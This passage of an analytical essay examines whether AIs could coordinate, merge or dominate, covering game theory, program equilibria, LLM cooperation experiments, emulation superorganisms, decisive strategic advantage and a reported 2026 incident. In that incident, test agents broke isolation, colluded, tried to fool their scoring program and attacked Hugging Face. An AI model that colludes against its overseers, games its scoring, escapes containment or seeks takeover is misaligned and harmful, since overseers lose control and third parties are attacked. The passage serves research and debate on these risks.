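
Suppose they meet every year with no known end, and each values a point next year at δ points today. This discount factor δ may reflect impatience or the chance that the relationship will end. Both follow the rule "cooperate until the other cheats, then cheat forever", which game theorists call a grim trigger. An AI that always cooperates gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). An AI that cheats gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. If δ is 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 points and cheating is worth 9.

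The threat is believable because once each AI expects the other to cheat forever, neither can gain by cooperating alone. But the threshold of 0.5 depends on the payoffs. If cheating yielded 50 instead of 5, the factor would have to be at least 47/49, or about 0.96. Slow detection also raises the threshold. If the victim notices only after two years of cheating, the cheater collects 5 twice, and the factor must be at least about 0.71. And if a single successful betrayal let one AI destroy the other, the victim could not retaliate at all. Repeated dealings therefore protect an agreement about river valleys much better than an agreement not to seize control of the world.

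### Reading each other's code

AIs might be able to cooperate without a long future together if each could check in advance how the other will act. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program to act for it, and the programs can read one another. Both players can submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and cheats otherwise.

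When both players do so, the texts match and each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then cheats. Neither player gains by switching, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium, in which the players cooperate even though they play the prisoner's dilemma only once.

Tennenholtz proved a much more general result: in games with any number of players, programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the river-valley game, each AI can always secure 1, so the AIs could also settle on programs under which the wetland AI always cooperates while the power-station AI tosses a coin and cheats on heads. The power-station AI would then get 4 on average and the wetland AI 1.5. Neither would gain by submitting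 a different program, because it would then get at most 1. Code inspection can therefore enforce unequal plans as well as equal ones, and the AIs still have to bargain over which to adopt.

Requiring an exact match also makes cooperation fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the program would cheat against a copy of itself that differed only by a comment, a note that doesn't affect what the program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Running the other program to see what it does isn't a simple remedy, because if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes.

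Barasz and colleagues proposed a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and cheats if it doesn't. The proof may use only Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, because each one's choice depends on the other's. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Suppose we can prove, in Peano arithmetic, the statement "if S has a proof, then S is true". The theorem says that S itself then has a proof. Let P be the claim that FairBot 1 cooperates and Q the claim that FairBot 2 cooperates. The argument runs as follows:

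1. By its design, FairBot 1 cooperates if Q has a proof, and FairBot 2 cooperates if P has a proof.
2. A proof of "P and Q" would give us a proof of P and a proof of Q.
3. So if "P and Q" has a proof, both programs cooperate, which makes "P and Q" true.
4. Peano arithmetic is strong enough to prove step 3. By Löb's theorem, it therefore also proves "P and Q".
5. Both FairBots find their proofs, given enough time to search, and cooperate.

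*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* restates the argument and separates whether two FairBots can cooperate from whether a player could gain by submitting a different program. A player couldn't gain this way, because if a program cheats against FairBot, there is no valid proof that it cooperates, so FairBot cheats too. Unlike the exact-match program, FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages. A practical version can search only proofs up to some length, but Barasz and colleagues say the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

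FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, so it gets 3 where it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this. It cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would cheat against one that always cheats. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but cheats against programs that always cooperate. So even very reliable cooperation between agents that read each other's code may not extend to anyone who would cooperate regardless.

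Programs can also cooperate without searching for proofs. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise runs the other program against itself and copies the result. The small probability ensures that the chain of programs running each other eventually ends. When two of these programs meet, the last one in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs of this type don't distinguish between opponents that behave the same way, even if their code differs.

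All these results assume that the program a player shows is the one that controls its actions. In Tennenholtz's setting, the players hand their programs to a shared computer, and each player then takes the action its program selected. Two AIs in different data centres would have to verify this themselves. Nobody can yet read a large neural network well enough to prove what it will do, but an AI might hand a particular decision to a short program that both sides can read. The other side would then have to verify that only this program controls the dams.

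### An outside enforcer

A third party can make cheating unprofitable if it can observe the cheating and impose a large enough loss. In the river-valley game, an AI gains 2 by cheating on a partner that cooperates, so a fine of more than 2 is enough if the enforcer catches every breach. If it catches only one breach in four, the fine must be more than 8. The enforcer also has to identify the cheater correctly, which is difficult if one AI can disguise its actions as another's. Finally, it must be able to collect the fine, which it can't do if the cheater has already moved its assets out of reach, so it might demand a deposit beforehand.

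*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers enforcers with more limited powers. Under a contract, the players agree on payments that depend on what each does. The power-station AI and the wetland AI might agree that if one cheats while the other cooperates, the cheater pays the other 3. The cheater then keeps 2 instead of 5, and its partner gets 3 instead of 0, so each does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Somebody still has to observe the actions and transfer the payments, which must be in something that both AIs value and can transfer.

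A mediator can get AIs to cooperate without punishing anyone directly. Each AI may let the mediator act for it, and the mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate on behalf of those who delegate if everyone does, and cheat on their behalf otherwise. An AI therefore risks nothing by delegating, and faces a cheating opponent if it stays out. The mediator needs to know who has delegated and control their moves, but it needs no power over anyone else.

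If the most powerful AIs in the world made a treaty, it would be difficult to find a third party that could impose large losses on them for breaking it. An enforcer strong enough to stop any member from leaving would turn the arrangement into dominance by the enforcer or whoever controls it. A mediator or a deposit avoids some of this danger because the members decide beforehand how much to put at risk.

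### Experiments with language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared several of these methods by having six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play four games in every combination. All four games tempt players to cheat at the group's expense, and the researchers told each model to maximise its own points. In the repeated games, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the last three rounds. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design and the players voted on which to use.

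The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where zero means everyone cheats and 100 per cent means everyone cooperates. The last column gives results for a simulated population in which users keep switching to the models that score best.

| Method | Average over all pairings | After users switch to better scorers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
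| Changing partners, with their records visible | 32% | Not calculated |
| Changing partners, with their past partners' records too | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The large differences surprised the researchers because, in theory, every method except visible records without the longer history has an equilibrium in which rational, forward-looking players cooperate throughout. The researchers also note that universal cheating remains an equilibrium under every method. Even a sound mechanism therefore doesn't ensure that agents will cooperate.

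Contracts did best partly because the experiment's software made the payments automatically, a mechanism two rival AIs would lack. The games also left little to bargain over, since joint cooperation gives every player the same payoff in all four. These results are all consistent with the forum participant's view that bargaining is the hard part.

The results are very different without enforcement. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose what to do, and nothing bound it to its announcement. When all five agents ran on the same model, they broke 0 to 98.6 per cent of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. Claude always did what it announced in a game that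 rewards agents for matching each other's effort, but broke 61.9 per cent of its announcements in one where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss for the group.

Agents sometimes cooperated even when they did not do what they had announced. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, a group does best if every agent orders a cheap meal. The Llama agents nearly always announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, and earned 2.99 each, close to the 3 that full cooperation earns. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their word almost as often but ordered expensive meals, and earned 2. When Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some agents treated announcements as binding and others ignored them. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. AIs from different developers would need a shared understanding of what counts as a promise before anyone could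 enforce a treaty between them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested cooperation through visible code. They first gave language models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84 per cent of the time after they scrambled nearly every name in the code.

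They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as above. The programs played ten matches of ten rounds each, and after every match the agents could read their opponent's code and rewrite their own. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

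The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. Most settled on simple reciprocal rules, such as cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Because every match had ten rounds, the agents could rely on retaliation, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have cooperated through code inspection alone. In a simulation of long-run competition, both non-deceptive and deceptive agents could persist once they were common. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both.

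Generalising from a few models is risky. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that none of twelve models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma at a rate within the 20 to 50 per cent range found in human studies. Each model either cooperated far more than people do or did not cooperate at all.

These games are very far from coordination on a world scale. The players had only a few possible actions and knew all the payoffs. They could not hide or copy themselves, and nobody could gain enough power in one round to end the game. No group of players could break away or shut a member out. An accuracy of 88 per cent on short programs is impressive, but a treaty whose members misjudged one party in eight would not last long. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list further limits of their study, including that it had only two players with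 complete access to each other's code, and that nobody formally verified the programs.

### Hidden copies and broken agreements

*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later forum post by Dai, claims that AIs will probably coordinate much more easily than people can, and on a larger scale. One critic replied that coordination might be much harder for AIs. People have bodies, so it is hard for them to hide from a government or act anonymously, but code that can copy itself anywhere in the world may easily break an agreement and escape punishment. AIs could also differ from one another far more than people do in their goals and ways of thinking, which would make it harder for them to predict each other.

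Greater intelligence helps agents cheat as well as detect cheating. This weakens the common argument that sufficiently intelligent AIs will see what they gain from coordination and find a way round the obstacles. As one participant in the discussion observed, the ability to see through deception may not grow faster than the ability to deceive.

Copying can also help the inspectors. An AI could give the other side a copy of itself to test in thousands of situations before signing an agreement, which nobody can do with a human diplomat. The forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* argues that this probably won't work, because the copy might realise that it is being tested, and AIs will find it as hard as people do to build a convincing test.

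Others expect coordination to be easy because many of the AIs will be copies of one system. One commenter on that post imagined billions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann running on servers around the world and deciding that they should be in charge. The sceptic who wrote the post didn't think they would decide anything collectively. Even near-copies might have trouble cooperating, and most would probably end up working for whichever group of people had created them or worked with them most closely.

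Software needs hardware, which is a stronger answer to the worry about hiding. A hidden copy of the wetland AI can't do much without computers and electricity, and large data centres are hard to conceal. A treaty could therefore monitor hardware instead of the number of copies. Punishment doesn't have to reach the copies either. If the wetland AI cares about wetlands and not its own survival, the threat of losing valleys deters it wherever its copies are. These methods work less well against an AI that needs little hardware to do serious damage, or whose goals nobody else can affect.

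## Whether perfectly coordinated agents count as one agent

If the power-station AI and the wetland AI solved every problem of bargaining and enforcement, they might carry out exactly the plan that a merged successor would have chosen. Some writers conclude that asking whether there were two AIs or one would then be meaningless. If they are right, there is no difference between merger and tight coordination for the AIs that cooperate best.

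### The equivalence claim

A participant in the forum debate about merging made the strongest version of the claim, arguing that two AIs that can communicate are already indistinguishable from one AI with a different utility function, so we can't meaningfully count AIs. On this view, two people also form a kind of single agent, though not a human one, and it may not be very smart if their goals conflict.

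For two AIs that coordinate perfectly, the argument runs as follows:

1. They choose a Pareto-optimal plan, because otherwise they would be passing up a change that helps one of them and hurts neither.
2. Any Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of their utility functions.
3. A single AI with that weighted sum as its utility function could have chosen the same plan.
4. Someone who sees only what gets built therefore can't tell the single AI from the pair.
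5. If nobody can tell them apart, there is no real difference between them.

The opening steps are ordinary economics. As another forum commenter pointed out, an outcome is economically efficient when it maximises some weighted compromise between the parties' interests. The economist Ronald Coase is known for the idea that people who can bargain at no cost will reach such an outcome regardless of who owns what at the start. Initial ownership affects how they divide the gains, and therefore which weights the outcome corresponds to.

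Obstacles to trade keep real people from achieving this. In the commenter's example, an information problem limits the price of some product, so cheap versions take over the market. Two people then each spend their resources on their own goals, although a trade would have served both better. The commenter argued that AIs with a compromise utility function would merely reach the efficiency that such obstacles keep other agents from reaching.

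By this standard, a perfectly efficient market with a million traders would also be one agent. Someone who holds the equivalence claim can accept that, but then we can't tell from the label "one agent" whether a trader could take her money elsewhere.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, claimed more cautiously in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent". He was arguing against plans to keep AIs safe by setting them against each other. Suppose people ask one AI to check another's designs for tiny machines. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve them.

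Yudkowsky also describes a version without such commitments, in which the designer hides in its design the code for a new superintelligence that will visibly divide the universe between the two AIs. His examples therefore include both a deal between separate agents and a jointly acceptable successor. The difference hardly matters to people who were relying on the checker to raise the alarm. But he doesn't say that the two AIs are one agent, and in the preceding item of his list he counts 20 superintelligences that have different utility functions and cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

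### What a weighted sum leaves out

The forum participant also argued, without relying on efficiency, that for any strategy two AIs would choose together, there could be a single AI that would choose it too. For example, if a paperclip AI and a staple AI would merge, or would destroy one of the two at random, some single AI with a slightly odd design would do the same.

This version of the argument would also count two armies at war as one agent. A single program could reproduce every move they make, and we could describe it as wanting exactly that war. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else. The equivalence claim is interesting only if the combined goals come from the members' own goals and let us predict what the pair will do next.

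A weighted sum of the members' goals sometimes predicts very little. Suppose the two AIs have to divide 100 units of electricity, and each values every unit equally. Every division is Pareto-optimal, since one AI can gain only what the other loses. A single agent that weighted both AIs' goals equally would be indifferent between an even split and giving everything to one AI. If the weights were 0.51 and 0.49, it would give everything to the AI with the larger weight. Two separate AIs with equal bargaining power have an obvious reason to choose the even split, but no choice of weights makes that split the only best option.

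One forum participant suggested that the AIs bargain over the probabilities of different weights and then draw the weights at random. If each AI had an equal chance of getting nearly all the weight, each would get 50 units on average, and both would care very much that the draw took place. But an agent that already gave the two goals equal weight would be just as happy to hand over all the electricity without a draw.

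### When circumstances change

Someone who watches long enough will see how the AIs respond to new circumstances. In the merger example, option X was worth 10 to the power-station AI and nothing to the wetland AI, Z was the reverse, and Y was worth 7 to each. A merged agent that gives the two AIs' values equal weight picks Y, and two separate AIs might well agree on Y too.

If the power-station AI grows so strong that it could get 8 on its own, while the wetland AI could get only 1, the power-station AI will refuse Y. But both would accept a coin toss between X and Y, which is worth 8.5 to the power-station AI and 3.5 to the wetland AI. A merged agent would keep choosing Y, because the change in strength doesn't affect its weights.

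A defender of equivalence could reply that the pair is a single agent whose utility function favours whichever side has more computers. But the two AIs would have wanted to get rid of that rule before they knew who would grow stronger. If each had an equal chance of growing stronger, renegotiating later would be worth 8.5 or 3.5 to each AI, an average of 6, while sticking to Y whatever happened would be worth 7. Perfect coordination over time would therefore mean committing to Y in advance.

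This creates a problem for the equivalence claim. If the AIs can bind themselves completely, they'll behave like a merged agent, but neither will be able to withdraw. If they can't, they will miss a plan that both prefer, so their coordination isn't perfect. The claim is most plausible for agents that have already given up the power to withdraw, but tight coordination, as defined here, requires them to keep some of it.

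But shifting priorities don't always mean that there are separate agents. If each AI is 90 per cent sure that *it* will be the stronger one, each expects 0.9 × 8.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 8 from renegotiating, and neither wants to settle on Y. They could build the same bet into a merged successor, whose weights would then change as Critch described. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to know whether the change followed a rule that the parties fixed beforehand or came from a new threat to leave.

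The loss of a member is easier to interpret. If a flood destroys all the wetland AI's computers, the power-station AI can abandon the treaty and switch from Y to X, unless an enforcer remains to stop it. A merged agent that lost the same computers would be weaker, but it would still choose Y. So would the survivor of two AIs that had each rewritten their goals to match the compromise, because both would have had the same goals.

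The possibility of such a loss also affects what the AIs do beforehand. The wetland AI has a reason to guard its own data centres and keep its own backups, even if joint protection would be cheaper, whereas a merged agent can put its backups wherever they are safest. An inspector might therefore find signs of separate agents even in years when the two followed the same plan without dispute.

A newcomer could also make one member a better offer. Suppose a third AI offers the wetland AI a deal worth 9 if it leaves, which would reduce the power-station AI's payoff to 2. The wetland AI will leave, or use the offer to demand more. A merged agent has no part that can accept an offer on its own behalf. It would value the arrangement at 5.5 (the average of 9 and 2) and refuse it, since Y is worth 7.

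If the newcomer instead offered 9 to the wetland side and 6 to the power-station side, the merged agent would accept, because the average is 7.5. In a coalition where each member has a veto, the power-station AI would refuse to drop from 7 to 6 unless someone compensated it. The merged agent can therefore be harder to split and more willing to sacrifice one founder's goals.

Larger coalitions can be unstable even if every member is perfectly rational. Suppose three AIs divide nine valleys by majority vote. Starting from three valleys each, two of them can cut out the third and take four and a half each. The excluded AI can then offer five valleys to one of those two and keep four for itself. Whatever the division, some majority can improve on it. In game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no group of members could improve on by acting together, and in this game the core is empty.

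### Consistent members and inconsistent groups

Groups can also fail to act like one agent because their decisions are inconsistent with each other. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses an example from legal theory in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

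| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge's answers are consistent, a court that decides every question by majority vote will find that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant isn't liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The court can follow the majority on every question and contradict itself, or stay consistent and overrule the majority on at least one.

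In the second example, three employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the equipment is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. For each condition, two of the three think it is met. But each employee thinks a different condition is not met, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise.

The same problem can develop slowly. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When they vote in September on whether to cut other spending, the party's earlier decisions limit what it can consistently decide. A coalition of AIs that settled each dispute by majority vote could gradually come to contradict itself in the same way.

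List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem if the new rule accepts any combination of views from members who are each consistent, gives every member equal weight, and decides every proposition in the same way. No such rule can guarantee that the group will always have a complete and consistent set of views that includes everything that follows from them. If the judges required unanimity, for example, they would avoid the contradiction but have no view on whether there was a contract, because they disagree about it.

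Intelligent agents could foresee this problem and choose a procedure that gives up one of the conditions. List and Pettit describe several options, which would produce rather different kinds of group. One is for the members to discuss the questions until their views converge. They don't have to agree completely. If we can arrange an odd number of members in a line so that, on every question, all the yes votes are on one side of all the no votes, majority voting always gives the views of the member in the middle.

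The group could also let one member decide, either always or only when the votes conflict. That ensures consistency but moves the group towards dominance, unless the others can overturn the decisions. Or the group could vote only on certain basic questions and accept whatever follows from the answers. The court would then hold the defendant liable, though only one judge thinks so.

If the employees vote only on the basic questions, they will give up the pay rise even though all of them would rather keep it. The group now reasons like a consistent agent, but its decision isn't Pareto-optimal given the members' preferences. Their unanimity rests on contradictory beliefs about the facts, like that of the two gentlemen who wanted a duel, so it's debatable how much it should count. Still, the equivalence claim assumes that giving members what they want and acting like one rational agent go together,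 and here the group acts like one rational agent without giving its members what they want. Numerical weights avoid the voting paradox, but only if the parties can agree on the weights and on how to combine their beliefs.

### Copies of one AI

Copies of one AI may not need a deal to coordinate, because they can start with the same goals and reason in the same way. Developers can also send one update to millions of them. One forum commenter concluded that treating millions of copies as one agent makes more sense than treating a nation as one.

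Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues in detail that copied minds are likely to unite. He discusses emulations, programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do almost any mental work. He thinks competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

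Much of the pressure to form superorganisms comes from productivity. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times. The owner could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would want to escape, but members of a superorganism would accept deletion. In a market where wages barely covered the cost of computers, superorganisms with even a modest advantage could drive out other emulations.

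Only a few suitable minds would have to accept this bargain, since they could supply all the copies. In a survey of philosophers cited by Shulman, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard being deleted and replaced with last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as soldiers accept the risk of dying for their country.

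A superorganism could also take risks in war that ordinary societies would not. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that would completely destroy an enemy but lead to retaliation that would kill 90 per cent of the attackers. People who care about their own lives would be horrified by these odds, but a superorganism could replace its lost members on new hardware and might regard the losses as routine.

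Because different experiences might change the copies' values, Shulman proposes replacing each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state after a short period of work. A government could staff its army, police and civil service this way. Two governments run by different superorganisms could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams, and regularly reset the teams so that neither side could use what the inspectors learned. The governments could form a singleton by adding more members to this arrangement. Each superorganism would have one set of goals, but the superorganisms would still coordinate with one another by treaty.

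The economist Robin Hanson disputed most of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, arguing that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Two rescue boats with the same aim may search the same stretch of sea if neither knows where the other is. Hanson also observed that species and human organisations share values strongly on small scales, as in a brain or a team, and much less on the scale of a nation or the world. He inferred that keeping values alike becomes harder in large systems, whose parts adapt to different conditions.

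Constant resets also have a drawback, because copies that learn different jobs become different minds. Hanson thought there might be no easy way to combine what they had learned, so an owner who insisted on a single version would get one that was fairly good at every job but worse at each than a specialist. He also expected property rights, contracts and trade to provide most of the benefits that Shulman described. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to stop running when it no longer earned enough to cover its expenses. Hanson thought Shulman had shown at most that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than ours, not that they would cover the world.

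The objection about learning is weaker for neural networks than for emulated brains. Engineers can already combine copies of a network trained for different purposes, though usually with some loss, and they can run a model for months without changing its parameters. The objection about coordination applies to any kind of copy, because no copy knows everything the others know.

Identical code doesn't guarantee identical goals. If a program's goal is "protect my own data centre", two copies in different data centres have different goals. A reader of Hanson's post similarly argued that emulations that all believe the individual comes first would share a value but wouldn't form a superorganism. Copies agree without a deal only if their goals refer to the same thing in the world, such as the total area of wetland, or if each copy cares about the others as much as itself.

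### Individuality in degrees

We may not have to choose between one agent and many. A September 2026 essay on whether individuality could survive the arrival of very powerful AI treats individuality as a matter of degree. On this account, an agent has more individuality the more features it has that we couldn't infer from its function, its surroundings and the pressures that shaped it. These features must also persist and help predict what the agent will do, so a file of random numbers attached to a mind wouldn't count.

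The essay compares the theory of relativity with a Dolly Parton song, which nobody else would have written in exactly the same way. If Einstein hadn't discovered relativity, somebody else would probably have found nearly the same theory within a decade or two, because the facts leave little room for variation. Likewise, if competition forced every AI towards one best design, there might be billions of AIs with almost nothing individual about them.

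Two conversations with a language model are separate events, but if the model's parameters don't change, the same underlying agent responds in both. Fine-tuning one copy makes it a little more of an individual, and further training makes it more so. The number of agents then depends on how much the copies differ, with no sharp threshold at which one agent becomes two.

Agents can differ from one another without being independent. The essay imagines a "supermind" that creates specialists for thousands of jobs and later reabsorbs what they have learned. The specialists might differ as much as liver cells and nerve cells do, but if the supermind can rewrite any of them at will, they are only extensions of it. The essay therefore adds the idea of sovereignty, which an agent has over the features of itself that the larger system couldn't change even if it wanted to.

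By this test, a treaty leaves the wetland AI in control of its own goals. If the power-station AI dominated it, the wetland AI might remain just as different from its rival, but it would keep its goals only with the rival's permission.

Great distance would provide some sovereignty, since no signal travels faster than light. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't help within the solar system, because the outer planets are only hours away at the speed of light, and human empires held together when messages took months. The essay also suggests that a part may see itself as independent while the whole sees it as misaligned, like a cancer in a body.

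### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of near-identical AI agents, which it had meant to keep isolated from one another. Some of them found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an inquiry by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research.

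About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

New agents kept arriving during the week while others finished, so many of the other 500 probably had little or no chance to take part, and their absence doesn't show that they decided to stay out. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and were active at the time, METR found that more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. The tens of thousands that never reached the board are even weaker evidence of what copies would do if asked.

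METR describes one agent that considered the attack and refused. According to the LessWrong version of METR's report, the agent thought the activity was malicious. Other agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but these doubts very rarely stopped them. The refusal is better evidence of independence than all the absences together, because this agent had the opportunity and turned it down.

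But the high participation rate doesn't make the 700 into one agent, since similar agents in similar positions may make the same choice simply because it suits each of them. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and each was trying to learn how to fool the program that would score its work. METR used AI tools to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven joined to get information about the scoring program or access to it, and only 21 showed an interest in helping their peers or the group. (An agent could have several reasons.)

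Cases where an agent's own task conflicted with the group's projects are more revealing. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that others could learn from the results. Shulman's superorganisms would do the same. But recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they often gave up little by volunteering.

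Other agents weighed their own prospects against the group's. One agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours, and another pressed it to keep its word. The agent that had first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before it would have finished, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the others. A merged agent would have weighed all the tasks by one standard, but this agent gave its own task extra weight.

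The agents needed very little bargaining. METR found only a few explicit trades and noticed no agents that took help while avoiding shared work. One agent assigned a large share of the work, and others often passed its assignments on. But the agents had to invent ways to claim a job, ask others to wait and veto a plan, and these didn't always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none and went ahead. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had published keys for this by 13 July. This record fits well with Hanson's point that similar values don't remove the work of coordination.

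The evidence has serious limits. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. METR warns that these AI readers may have exaggerated how well coordinated the activity was, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail. The agents under study also all worked under similar incentives, and for only a few days. Offering some of them a pass on their own tasks in return for leaving the group would have been a stronger test of their independence.

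## Dominance by one actor over the rest

Dominance is power over others, so it doesn't depend on the number of agents or goals on either side. If a thousand copies of an AI overpowered humanity, it would matter little to humans whether the copies were one agent or a thousand.

### Strength, security and the fate of rivals

The strongest actor isn't always dominant. Suppose the power-station AI has 40 per cent of the world's computers, and nine equal rivals share the other 60 per cent. It is six times as strong as any one of them but weaker than all nine together. It would be dominant only if it could keep them from combining against it or catching up.

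An actor may also be impossible to defeat yet unable to command anyone. If the power-station AI had perfect defences but no means of attack, it could keep its own valleys forever but could not make the wetland AI give up any. Two AIs with such defences could coexist indefinitely without either dominating the other.

A dominant actor can rule its former rivals or eliminate them, but the power to eliminate them isn't enough to make it dominant. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic entry *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because the dominant actor may also have to be safe from existing and future attacks. Two countries with nuclear weapons may each be able to destroy the other, yet neither is safe from attack. An AI that killed everyone with a pathogen, and then broke down because nobody was left to repair its power supply, would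 have eliminated its rivals without ruling anything.

### How a lead becomes decisive

The term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for world domination, comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Whether a lead is large enough depends on the capabilities of others. According to the topic entry, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

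Bostrom thought that a leading AI project's chance of gaining this advantage depends largely on how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. To estimate how far apart rival projects might be, he looked at six Cold War technologies, including the atomic bomb and human spaceflight, and found that the runner-up was one to 60 months behind the leader. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before anyone else starts, but several projects will probably go through it together if it takes decades.

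Even a medium-length transition to superintelligence can turn a modest lead into a decisive one. In Bostrom's example, the transition takes a year and one project is six months ahead. Progress is slow for nine months, until the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. It then reaches superintelligence in three months. When the leader finishes, its rival is only six months into the transition and three months away from the point where progress speeds up.

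Leaks and imitation help rivals catch up, and governments may tax the leader or break it up. But a rival too far behind may no longer understand what it is trying to copy. Bostrom also thought an AI system would keep secrets better than a company, because its parts need not have goals of their own and it has no unhappy employees for rivals to bribe.

In a forum debate about whether a company could gain a decisive lead, one participant imagined a project that hoarded its own inventions while buying or copying everyone else's. A critic replied that the project would need chips and energy from the rest of the economy, so competitors that sold their technology would earn more and overtake it. The first participant thought investors could fund such a project for several years, which might be long enough to gain the lead. They still disagreed about companies, but both found it more plausible that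 a major state could pull ahead.

In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest share of world output. He thought governments were much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize everyone else's. Another participant answered that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can steal, or can disrupt its opponents' ability to work together.

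The same discussion covered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states with millions of inhabitants. Critics pointed out that the Spaniards had help from disease and many local allies. One reply was that an AI could use human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between people. On this view, the relevant measure of an AI's strength may include everyone it can get to fight for it, which is much harder to estimate than its budget.

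### Why the holder might not use it

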